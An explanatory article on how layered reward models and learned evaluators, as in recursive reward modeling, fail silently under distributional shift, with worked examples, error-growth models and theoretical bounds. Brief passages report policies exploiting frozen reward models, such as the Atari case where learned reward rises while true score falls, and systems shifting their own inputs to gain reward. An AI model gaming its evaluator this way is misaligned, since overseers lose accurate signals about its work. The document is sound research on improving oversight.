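# Distributional shift in layered reward models: how a learned evaluator can fail unnoticed on tasks unlike its training data

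## Reward models, levels of recursion and distributional shift

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, and developers use the scores to train that system. They use reward models for qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the readability of a summary. The technique became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

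All of this depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Some work is too long or too technical for an unaided person to judge, so researchers have proposed layered schemes in which AI systems from one stage of training help people judge the outputs of the next. A team based mainly at DeepMind proposed one such scheme, recursive reward modeling, in 2018. But each stage may have to judge work unlike anything in its training data. Statisticians call this mismatch distributional shift, and machine-learning models often become unreliable under it.

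### Learning scores from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for reward models, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The team asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. The team trained a neural network on these choices and used its output as the agent's reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviors such as a backflip. The procedure is much the same for language models, except that people compare two responses to one prompt.

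A reward model for text is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r. Training needs a rule that connects two such numbers to a human choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, provides one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

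Training adjusts the model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to summary A and 0.5 to summary B of the same chapter. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.82. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap a little. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.70 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about four and a half times as large.

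A reward model learns to predict which response a person will choose, which may not be the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its authors agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and that the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model trained on such choices will tend to reward broken links too.

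*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output only a score, from generative ones, which write a critique and derive the score from it. Some reward models score a whole answer, and others score each step of the reasoning. In work on mathematics and code, researchers often call any of these a verifier.

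### Training a policy on the scores

The system that produces the outputs is the policy. For each prompt x it writes a response y, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective, in Lambert's account, is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the model it started as, π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to raise its score, including into regions where the reward model had little or no training data.

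Lambert describes three steps in OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 recipe on which many later ones build. OpenAI first tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and then trained the policy against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts. In the last step, the reward model scored the responses, and people did not rate each new one. Christiano and colleagues had earlier trained the reward model and the policy at the same time instead. They sent people new clips of the current policy's behavior throughout training, so the reward model kept receiving labels on the kind of behavior it was scoring.

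### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from tasks where an unaided person cannot judge the outcome. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network too complex, and the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem arrive too late. Their remedy is to repeat reward modeling with help:

1. Train an agent A(1) by ordinary reward modeling, with feedback from a user who works alone.
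2. At each later step k, let the previous agent A(k−1) help the user evaluate outcomes, and use the resulting feedback to train A(k).

The assistant can help in many ways, such as summarizing large amounts of data, solving a sub-problem that the user has separated out, or interpreting the internals of A(k). Each round is a level. Level 1 relies on unaided human judgment, and level k relies on judgments that people make with help from level k−1.

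Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Giving feedback to such an agent is slow and laborious, because the user would have to read a whole novel to judge it. So an assistant extracts the plotline, checks spelling and grammar, summarizes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each job covers one aspect of the book and involves far less writing than the novel itself, and most educated people could do it. The assistant also learns these jobs by reward modeling.

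The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The recursion depends on the second assumption, since the assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues admit exceptions, such as a bare answer to a yes-or-no question, which can be as hard to judge as to produce because there is nothing else to inspect. They argue that the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation.

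Distributional shift specifically threatens the assumption about intentions. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning models perform poorly outside their training distribution, and say this is relevant to the assumption but does not contradict it. They are right in principle, because training would recover the correct reward function given unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough model. But the right distribution for level k includes the outputs of an agent that does not exist yet when level k−1 begins.

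They also compare the scheme to logic. In plain reward modeling, an agent proposes a behavior x and the user checks whether it is good, which resembles settling a statement of the form "there is an x such that φ(x)". With one assistant, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)". Agent A(2) proposes x, A(1) replies with some y, such as an objection, and the user judges the two together. Each further level adds another quantifier, and mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with finitely many quantifiers. The analogy better supports the claim that the scheme could cover many tasks than the claim that it would evaluate them reliably, because "for every y" means x must withstand even the strongest possible objection, while a trained assistant produces the kinds of objection that earned reward in training.

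The user also has to split the evaluation into parts that cover every aspect of the task, because A(k) may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues hoped that, if errors stay bounded, one could extend the argument to the whole hierarchy by induction, but they left open whether small errors at one level grow at the next.

### Which part trained on what

Terms like "the evaluator" are ambiguous in a layered scheme because several things do the evaluating. The table shows two levels of the novel example, where R(k) is the reward model that trains A(k).

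| Object | Job | Source of its training signal |
|---|---|---|
| R(1), the assistant's reward model | Scores plot summaries and similar help | Comparisons by people working alone |
| A(1), the assistant | Writes the summaries | Scores from R(1) |
| R(2), the novelist's reward model | Scores novels | Comparisons by people working with A(1) |
| A(2), the novelist | Writes novels | Scores from R(2) |
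| The human | Compares outputs at both levels | None; at level 2, much of the evidence comes from A(1) |

R(1) never scores a novel. It learns only from the kinds of assistance tasks that developers sampled during its training, such as summaries of existing short stories. When A(1) later summarizes the books that A(2) writes, its behavior still reflects R(1)'s scores on those earlier summaries. Any kind of error that R(1) misses can therefore affect the human's judgment at level 2, and through it R(2), even though R(2) trained on entirely different texts. Leike and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They present the levels in sequence for clarity, but suggest that training all the agents jointly might make more sense in practice, so that each one trains on the right distribution.

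### Two kinds of shift

Distributional shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is applied to. For an input x with correct label y, the shift can occur in p(x), which describes how often each input occurs, or in p(y|x), which describes the correct label for a given input.

Covariate shift occurs when p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The correct label for a car is still "car", but the brightness and contrast have changed. Concept shift occurs when p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays fixed, so the same inputs now have different right answers.

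For a reward model, x is a prompt with two responses, and y is the better response. Suppose R(1) learned from summaries of short stories and now has to score summaries of 900-page novels, so the inputs x have changed. Suppose instead that the summaries stay the same but their purpose changes. People at level 1 wanted something short and pleasant to read, while a judge at level 2 needs to know that the plot stops making sense in chapter 30. A smooth summary that was the better response at level 1 may no longer be the better one at level 2. Training on more varied texts labeled by the old standard would help with the longer novels but not with the new purpose, which makes some of the old labels wrong. A detector that looks only for unusual inputs would also miss the change in purpose, because the inputs look ordinary.

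Covariate shift and concept shift are hard to separate when the new inputs never occurred in the old data, because the two datasets share no inputs at which to compare labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) pairs old inputs with new ones to minimize the total distance between them, then compares labels across the pairs.

Researchers call data in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution if they do not. The resemblance is a matter of degree, and some changes do more harm than others. According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, many reward models, especially discriminative ones, perform worse when the subject, the difficulty of the questions or the format of the reasoning changes.

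Leike and colleagues consider distributional shift more severe for a reward model than for a policy. Further training can sometimes repair a policy that fails in new conditions, provided the reward model still works. If the reward model has failed, the same training pushes the policy toward the wrong target. Policy training can also cause the shift, because every update changes the responses that the reward model must score next. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses the term auto-induced distribution shift for a related effect, in which an AI system changes its own input distribution to obtain more reward.

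### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give the example of a weather forecaster who is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated but of little use. Thies and colleagues found that the calibration of RLHF reward models correlated strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a standard benchmark.

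The calibration of a reward model built on the Bradley-Terry rule is easy to check, because the gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. With a gap of 1.5, they should prefer it about 82% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports this check for Anthropic's reward models. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The team trusted the calibration only for data like the training set and for scores within the range it had tested.

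A separate test shows why the restriction was sensible. On a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose correctly 86% of the time but made three confident mistakes. In the worst, it strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to a reply that admitted ignorance. The team suggested that it might have made this mistake because people had written both replies, while its training data contained only text from models.

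A model is therefore calibrated only relative to a particular set of data. Thies and colleagues show how fragile calibration can be with the example of a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on some days in each of two seasons. It rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in the other, so the forecast looks perfectly calibrated over an equal mix of the two. If all the new data come from the drier season, the same forecast is ten percentage points too high, although neither the forecaster nor the weather has changed. A reward model that passes a calibration check on mixed data can fail in the same way when the mix changes.

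### Layered systems today

Recursive reward modeling in its full form remains a proposal. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it among the proposed mechanisms for using AI to extend human judgment, alongside AI critics and debate between AI systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps the central idea, systematically reducing questions that are too hard for people to supervise to ones they can supervise, under the name amplified oversight.

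Developers already use learned evaluators to judge other learned evaluators. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of mathematical proofs partly on scores from a meta-verifier, a model that judges the verifier's assessments, and then used the verifier to train a proof writer. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on scores from an up-to-date copy of itself that audits its reasoning. *Counsel* (2026) supplies human assessments of AI judges' critiques as training data for models that judge other judges.

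*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses the extra layer only for measurement. Its meta-verifier grades how well models check proofs. The models' average success rate at rejecting flawed proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points once the grading required sound reasons as well as a correct verdict, because some of the correct verdicts had rested on bad reasons.

All four are layered in the sense that matters for distributional shift, because one model's judgment depends on how well another model judges. They resemble the 2018 scheme, but their upper layer checks a judge's work on much the same kind of task, while Leike and colleagues wanted each assistant to help a person judge a broader task than the one before.

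The critic models in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) come closer to a level-1 assistant. The OpenAI team used RLHF to train models to point out problems in code, so that people could evaluate the code more accurately. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the record of such methods mixed because people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. This is a little harsh, since teams of people and critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Most of those tasks involved no code, so they were outside the critics' training distribution.

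## How the shift arises between levels and why it can go unnoticed

Recursive reward modeling moves each new agent into a broader domain than the last, so some distributional shift between levels is part of the design. The new task may be longer, harder or of a different kind. Shift also arises because models start to write a reward model's inputs, because the policy changes as it trains, and because people begin to judge the work by a different standard. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

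### Four sources of shift

A reward model can lose most of its skill when the task changes. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a reward model trained on comparisons of mathematical solutions chose correctly in 97.9% of new comparisons of the same kind and in 91.8% when the subject stayed the same but the wording differed. In other domains its accuracy was 56.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of a model trained on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of chat comparisons, fell less, from 71.4% to 61.6%.

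Layered schemes also create tasks that nobody set out to train for. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a more general scheme that includes recursive reward modeling. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the model then learns from the combined answer. The researchers warn that the training questions must cover every subquestion that arises, as well as the questions people care about. A request for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document may produce dozens of narrow subquestions that no user would ever ask.

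The second source of shift is that models produce the inputs. To save human effort, the same team trained a "human predictor" to imitate the person who splits the questions and combines the answers. This predictor has to respond to the assistant's answers, which are random early in training and become informative later. A predictor trained only on early transcripts would probably learn to ignore those answers, even after they became informative, so the team kept updating it throughout training.

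Policy training causes shift even when the task stays the same. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token responses, and a reward model trains on a tiny fraction of them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that as a policy trains, its responses move further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment that shows the result. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted.

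Finally, the standard for a good answer can change. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, Leike and colleagues distinguish low-level feedback on spelling, fluency and tone from high-level feedback on plot and character, which people cannot give one paragraph at a time. Suppose a reward model trained on low-level feedback scores a well-written paragraph that kills off a character the plot needs ten chapters later. The paragraph deserves a low score when judged on plot, even though it deserves a high one by the standard the model learned.

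All four can arise when a team moves from reviewing short scripts to reviewing large programs. The programs are longer, a model now writes them, and its style drifts toward whatever passes review. A shortcut that was harmless in a throwaway script, such as a fixed file path, also becomes a flaw in software that other people must maintain.

### Why the scores give no warning

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observe that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently on unexpected inputs instead of issuing warnings. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, defines a failure as invisible if every measurement in use stays within the range it has when the system works. During training, those measurements are typically the loss, the reward curve and some benchmark scores. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses a narrower definition,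 in which a failure is silent if the classifier gets a case wrong and its confidence score does not flag the error.

A reward model can fail unnoticed because it returns a score for any input. The network applies the same arithmetic to whatever numbers it receives and gives no error when an input is unlike its training data. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of 3 between two scores always means a probability of about 95% that the higher-scoring response is preferred, whether or not the responses resemble the training data. Leike and colleagues add that modern networks typically extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the estimated reward can approach plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme.

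The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses does not reliably shrink when its accuracy falls. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* covers implicit reward models, which derive a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of a response. One trained on mathematics chose correctly in 97.2% of familiar comparisons but only 51.5% when the wording differed, yet the average gap between its scores fell by only a quarter, from 1.38 to 1.04. An ordinary reward model's gap did shrink sharply in other domains, from 1.72 to 0.25, so a small gap can be a useful warning. Researchers have also built out-of-distribution detectors that look for subtler signs.

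The standard accuracy test misses the change too. Developers set aside some labeled comparisons before training and test the reward model on them afterwards, so these comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data. As long as the reward model and the test set stay the same, the result will too, whatever the policy now produces.

A person might notice what the test misses, but at level 2 they work from the assistant's report. A report that lists no flaws looks the same whether the program is sound or the assistant has missed a flaw. To find out which, the person would have to read the whole program, which the scheme is meant to avoid.

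The person's judgments then become training labels for the next reward model, and developers hold some of them back as a test. If the assistant misses one kind of flaw, programs with that flaw count as good in both the training and test sets. A reward model that has learned to approve these programs therefore passes the test. The policy's average score also rises, as it would in a successful run.

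Whether anyone could detect such a failure depends on what else they can measure. Bajaj calls blindness incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has deployed it, and structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure. As a structural case, Bajaj cites a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. At one step, the code used an average over a whole response where it needed a separate value for each token. The loss fell as usual, and nobody noticed the error until a contributor compared the code with the specification of the DeepSeek-V3 model. Calling this case structural is debatable, since that comparison was possible all along. In reward models, blindness is incidental at level 1, because people can label a sample of new outputs themselves. It comes close to structural at levels where nobody can judge the outputs without the assistant.

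### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are flawed. An assistant reviews them, and people approve every program in which it reports no flaw. On programs like those in its training data, the assistant catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The model then writes 1,000 larger programs, of which 300 are again flawed. The assistant raises no more false alarms than before, but it catches only 40% of the flawed programs.

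| | Familiar programs | Larger programs |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs caught, out of 300 | 270 | 120 |
| Sound programs wrongly flagged, out of 700 | 35 | 35 |
| Programs approved | 695 | 845 |
| Flawed programs among those approved | 30 (4.3%) | 180 (21.3%) |

The approval rate has risen from 69.5% to 84.5%, which looks like progress. Suppose the team assumes that the assistant still works as well as it did on familiar programs. If f is the number of flawed programs, then

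0.95 × (1,000 − f) + 0.10 × f = 845

and f is about 124. The team would conclude that the writer now produces fewer than half as many flawed programs as before, and that only about 12 of them slipped through. In fact the writer has not improved at all, and 180 slipped through.

Liu and colleagues advise developers to track rejection rates, score distributions, disagreement among verifiers, and outputs with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. In this example the rejection rate falls from 30.5% to 15.5%, but it would fall whether the writer improved or the assistant got worse. Their advice to check whether the policy improves on independent tests, as well as under the reward model that trained it, is more useful here.

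The errors also carry over to the next reward model. The assistant's verdicts are wrong on 215 of the larger programs, with 180 missed flaws and 35 false alarms. On a test that used these verdicts as the right answers, a reward model that copied them perfectly would score 100%, while one that judged every program correctly would score 78.5%. A developer choosing by test accuracy would therefore pick the model that approves flawed programs.

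The example is optimistic in assuming that the writer's flaw rate stays at 30%. In real training, the writer loses no reward for a flaw that the assistant misses. If programs with that flaw are also easier to write, training may make the flaw more common.

### Joint training and online feedback

The most direct response is to keep every level's training data up to date. If developers train all the agents jointly, as Leike and colleagues suggested, the assistant practices on programs the current writer produces, and the reward model learns from verdicts on those programs. Leike and colleagues also recommended online feedback, in which people keep labeling outputs while the policy trains. When the policy finds a loophole, people see the outputs that exploit it and can close it with their next labels. The frozen reward model in the Atari experiment received no such corrections.

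The amplification experiments give this reply some support, because they show that a set of learners can train stably while the data for each keep shifting. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei ran four processes in parallel, so that the assistant and the human predictor kept learning from each other's latest outputs. They tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes. The assistant learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. The method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labeled answers.

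But in these experiments, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human. It could split every new question by a fixed procedure, so its guidance stayed reliable as the data changed. In other settings, joint training needs an equally reliable source of guidance.

Suppose the team in the invented example samples another 1,000 larger programs and labels them with the assistant's help. The programs now come from the right distribution, but the assistant still misses 60% of the flawed ones, so the reward model trains on more flawed programs labeled as good.

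Retraining the assistant on larger programs would help more, and people can do some of the labeling. If the assistant reports that a line can divide by zero, a person can check that line, which is much easier than searching the whole program. These checks can teach the assistant to raise fewer false alarms, but they don't reveal the flaws it fails to report.

Asking for several reviews of each program would close part of the gap. If four reviews each had an independent 40% chance of catching a flaw, at least one would catch it 87% of the time, and people could reward the review that did. But if the assistant has never learned to recognize that kind of flaw, all four reviews miss it. Joint training can therefore make an assistant more reliable on cases it sometimes gets right, but it provides little training signal on cases the assistant always gets wrong.

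Online feedback also arrives late, because people can only label what the policy has already done. Leike and colleagues wanted people to judge hypothetical outcomes in advance as well. They acknowledged that distributional shift would make it hard for a model to generate realistic examples of situations the agent has never visited.

### Retraining when no single decision is costly

Late corrections may be good enough if little can go wrong in the meantime. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) considers a setting in which people care only about a system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it, and these lapses do little harm in total.

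The formal version compares the system with an ideal one. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at step t and acts ideally at every later step. Let ρ be the most that any single output can change this value, and let k be the number of steps that pass before the system has learned from a given decision. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions within

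O(ρ k √T)

This total grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If T increases a hundredfold, the bound increases only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten.

To argue for the bound, Christiano divides the total loss among the individual decisions. Let y_t be the actual output at step t and y*_t the ideal one. The value of the future after the actual output at step t is the same as its value given an ideal output at step t+1, because U_t already assumes ideal behavior from then on. The intermediate terms therefore cancel:

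U_0(y*_0) − U_T(y_T) = Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

The left side is the total loss, and each term on the right is the loss from one decision. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, achieves a √T bound on such a sum when the loss function is convex, which ensures that no local minimum is worse than the global one. Neural networks do not have convex loss functions, but Christiano expects a similar bound anyway, because any difficulty in training should limit the ideal system as well as the actual one.

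This is a good answer to shift in the inputs of a policy. But the argument starts by supposing that developers can compute U_t exactly, which gives them a perfect objective to train on. Christiano admits that they cannot, and suggests aiming for a system that does as well as the ideal one in expectation. In a layered scheme the reward model supplies the objective, and its accuracy is exactly what is in doubt. Suppose its systematic errors cost an average of b per decision. Retraining on its scores does not remove that cost, so the total loss becomes

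O(ρ k √T) + bT

If T increases a hundredfold, so does the second term. Each flawed program may do little harm, but retraining against an assistant that keeps missing the same flaws will never remove them.

Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. He describes generalizing from questions people can evaluate to questions they cannot as a core issue within that problem. He also warns that a world of small decisions could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

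In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what the argument would need in practice. Their hypothetical system is an AI research agent that a company runs in an offline data center. Two AI debaters argue over whether each answer is correct, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results during deployment. For this to keep the agent's error rate low, the judge must reliably reward correct answers and the updates must come often enough. The deployment must also tolerate some errors, so Buhl and colleagues say the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors could cause great harm.

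The need for a reliable judge reintroduces distributional shift. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out during training, but not its systematic ones. They therefore limit the agent to questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias. They also propose comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but concede that good results there may not carry over to fields without known answers. Frequent retraining does not solve this problem, because the company would still rely on a judge it had tested only on other kinds of questions.

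### Whether errors grow from level to level

Even small errors could matter if each level adds to the errors it inherits. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow in this way, and suggested that developers might dampen them with ensembles of agents or with agents trained to look for mistakes. A simple model makes the question precise. Let e_k be the error rate at level k, let a be the number of errors that each inherited error causes at the next level, and let b be the rate of new errors that the shift introduces:

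e_(k+1) = a · e_k + b

Suppose the error rate is 2% at level 1, and each later level multiplies the previous level's rate by a and adds b = 2 percentage points from the shift. If a is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%. If a is 1, it rises by 2 points per level, reaching 10% at level 5. If a is 1.5, it reaches 26% at level 5. Theory can bound b under certain assumptions, and experiments with stacked evaluators, such as an OpenAI project on summarizing whole books, can help estimate a. But the task changes from level to level, so a value measured where people can check the answers may not hold at higher levels.

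Ensembles reduce errors only if their members make different mistakes. If three assistants are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all three learned from the same data and fail on the same unfamiliar inputs, the vote is still wrong 1% of the time. Distributional shift tends to cause such shared failures because it exposes gaps in the assistants' shared training data.

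Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a more general reason to expect damping. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps people notice and correct their mistakes. Such an agent may have an imperfect idea of what its overseer wants, but it can still know that the overseer would prefer the idea to improve. It would therefore help build successors that better match what the overseer wants. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps do not lead off the path. If values drift as people combine agents into more capable systems, those systems will keep trying to correct the drift, unless it grows large enough to destroy their corrigibility.

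This argument is more about what an agent is trying to do than what it can recognize. An assistant that misses 60% of flawed programs may still be willing to report every flaw. Christiano notes that his discussion mostly applies on the training distribution, and that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of robustness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that good properties survive at all when systems are built in layers. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines well-meaning people who each handle a small part of a huge computation that none of them understands. Their good intentions do not carry over to the output, because none of them can see what the computation is for. He also asks how quickly any guarantee weakens when developers train imperfect copies of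 people, build systems from those copies, and then train imperfect imitations of those systems.

His answer depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy that behaved exactly like a trustworthy person, only slightly less intelligent, would preserve most of the guarantee, but one that people merely could not distinguish from a person would preserve none of it, because it might differ in any way that people cannot detect. A reward model that passes every test people can devise resembles the second copy when it evaluates work that people cannot check.

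In replies that appear alongside Yudkowsky's objections, Christiano agrees that aligned parts can add up to a misaligned whole, and says that imperfect copies will "mess up all over the place". He aims to keep such mistakes from making the system misaligned, even if they make it less capable, partly by having each weaker agent overseen by a smarter one that has insight into how it reasons. He thinks much of the dispute is about how far people can break thinking into separate parts, and proposes to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expect different results and running the experiments.

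## What the theory proves about reward models outside their training data

Theorems can bound how much a reward model's error rate grows when its inputs change, but every such bound depends on an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

### What coverage guarantees

Suppose a reward model makes the wrong choice in 1% of comparisons like those it trained on, and no comparison is more than 10 times as common in the new data as in the old. Its error rate on the new data is then at most 10%. More generally, if no comparison is more than C times as common in the new data, an error rate of e becomes at most C · e.

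The proof takes one line. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the shares of case x in the old and new data, and let err(x) be 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

new error rate = Σ p_new(x) · err(x) ≤ Σ C · p_old(x) · err(x) = C · e

This assumes covariate shift, in which the right answer to each case stays the same. The error rate reaches the limit when all the mistakes fall on cases that have become C times as common. For example, a reward model might fail on all programs that run several tasks at once and no others. If such programs made up 1% of the old data and make up 10% of the new, the model's error rate rises from 1% to 10%.

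No finite C exists for cases that never occurred in the old data. The model could be wrong about all of them without affecting its old error rate. If they make up 30% of the new data, and C is 10 for the rest, the limit is 10% + 30% = 40%.

For text, C can be very large even when two policies write similarly. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did, the whole response becomes 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times as likely. With an error rate of 1%, any C above 100 makes the bound useless, because the bound then exceeds 100%.

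### How the factors multiply over several levels

If the evaluator at each level learns to reproduce the previous one's verdicts exactly, and C is 10 at every step, an error rate of 1% on level-1 work can become 10% on level-2 work and 100% on level-3 work. With C = 2, it can still reach 64% by level 7. This worst case is the earlier model of error growth, e_(k+1) = a · e_k + b, with a = C and b = 0.

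Errors compound this way only if the inherited mistakes fall, at every step, on cases that become more common. If the mistakes are unrelated to which cases become more common, the error rate stays at e. Policy training makes compounding more likely, because it increases the share of outputs that the reward model overrates. Trusted labels at any level would stop the compounding, because the next evaluator would no longer inherit the earlier mistakes.

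Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a similar chain, in which each classifier labels slightly newer data and the next one trains on those labels. In one test, classifiers sorted high school portraits by gender. A classifier trained on photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photos from those years, but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Training it on its own labels for the newest photos raised the 75% to 77%, while working through the years in between raised it to 84%, so adapting in small steps can work better than adapting all at once.

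Their theorem covers linear classifiers that keep a margin, a gap of width γ between the boundary and most of the examples. If every example moves by less than γ from one step to the next, most examples stay on the correct side, and most of the new labels are right. If examples move by at most ρ, each step multiplies the loss by at most

2 / (1 − ρ/γ)

and adds a small amount for limited data and for the best classifier's own errors. When examples move by half the margin, the factor is 4. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss really does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps even with unlimited unlabeled data. On a scale from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.01 reaches 0.5 within 14 steps.

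Errors can also add up instead of multiplying. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, assume that a small change in the input changes the classifier's output only slightly. They measure shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the old examples and their labels to turn them into the new ones. After T steps of average size Δ, with n unlabeled examples per step, the final loss is at most

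ε_0 + O(TΔ + T/√n)

plus a term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows. Here ε_0 is the loss at the start. In the model of error growth, a is now 1 and b depends on the size of the shift. This need not conflict with the exponential example, since a steep enough straight line stays above a doubling curve until the loss reaches its ceiling.

The proof uses the fact that moving the data by a distance Δ raises a smooth classifier's loss by at most a constant times Δ, however large the loss was before. The same argument works for a classifier that is never retrained, so the protection comes from smoothness, not repeated retraining. The distance also includes changes in the labels, so Δ can be large even when the inputs look the same, and computing it requires labels for the new data.

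### Low training error with high regret

These bounds take the new data as given, but during training the policy produces the new data and moves toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when low error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy π by its regret,

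Reg(π) = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

where J(π) is the true reward the policy earns on average, and J_max and J_min are the most and least that any policy could earn. The best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

For a given error ε and regret L, a training distribution D counts as safe if, for every reward model with average error of at most ε on D, any policy that maximizes the learned reward has regret below L. The error is measured as a fraction of the true reward's range.

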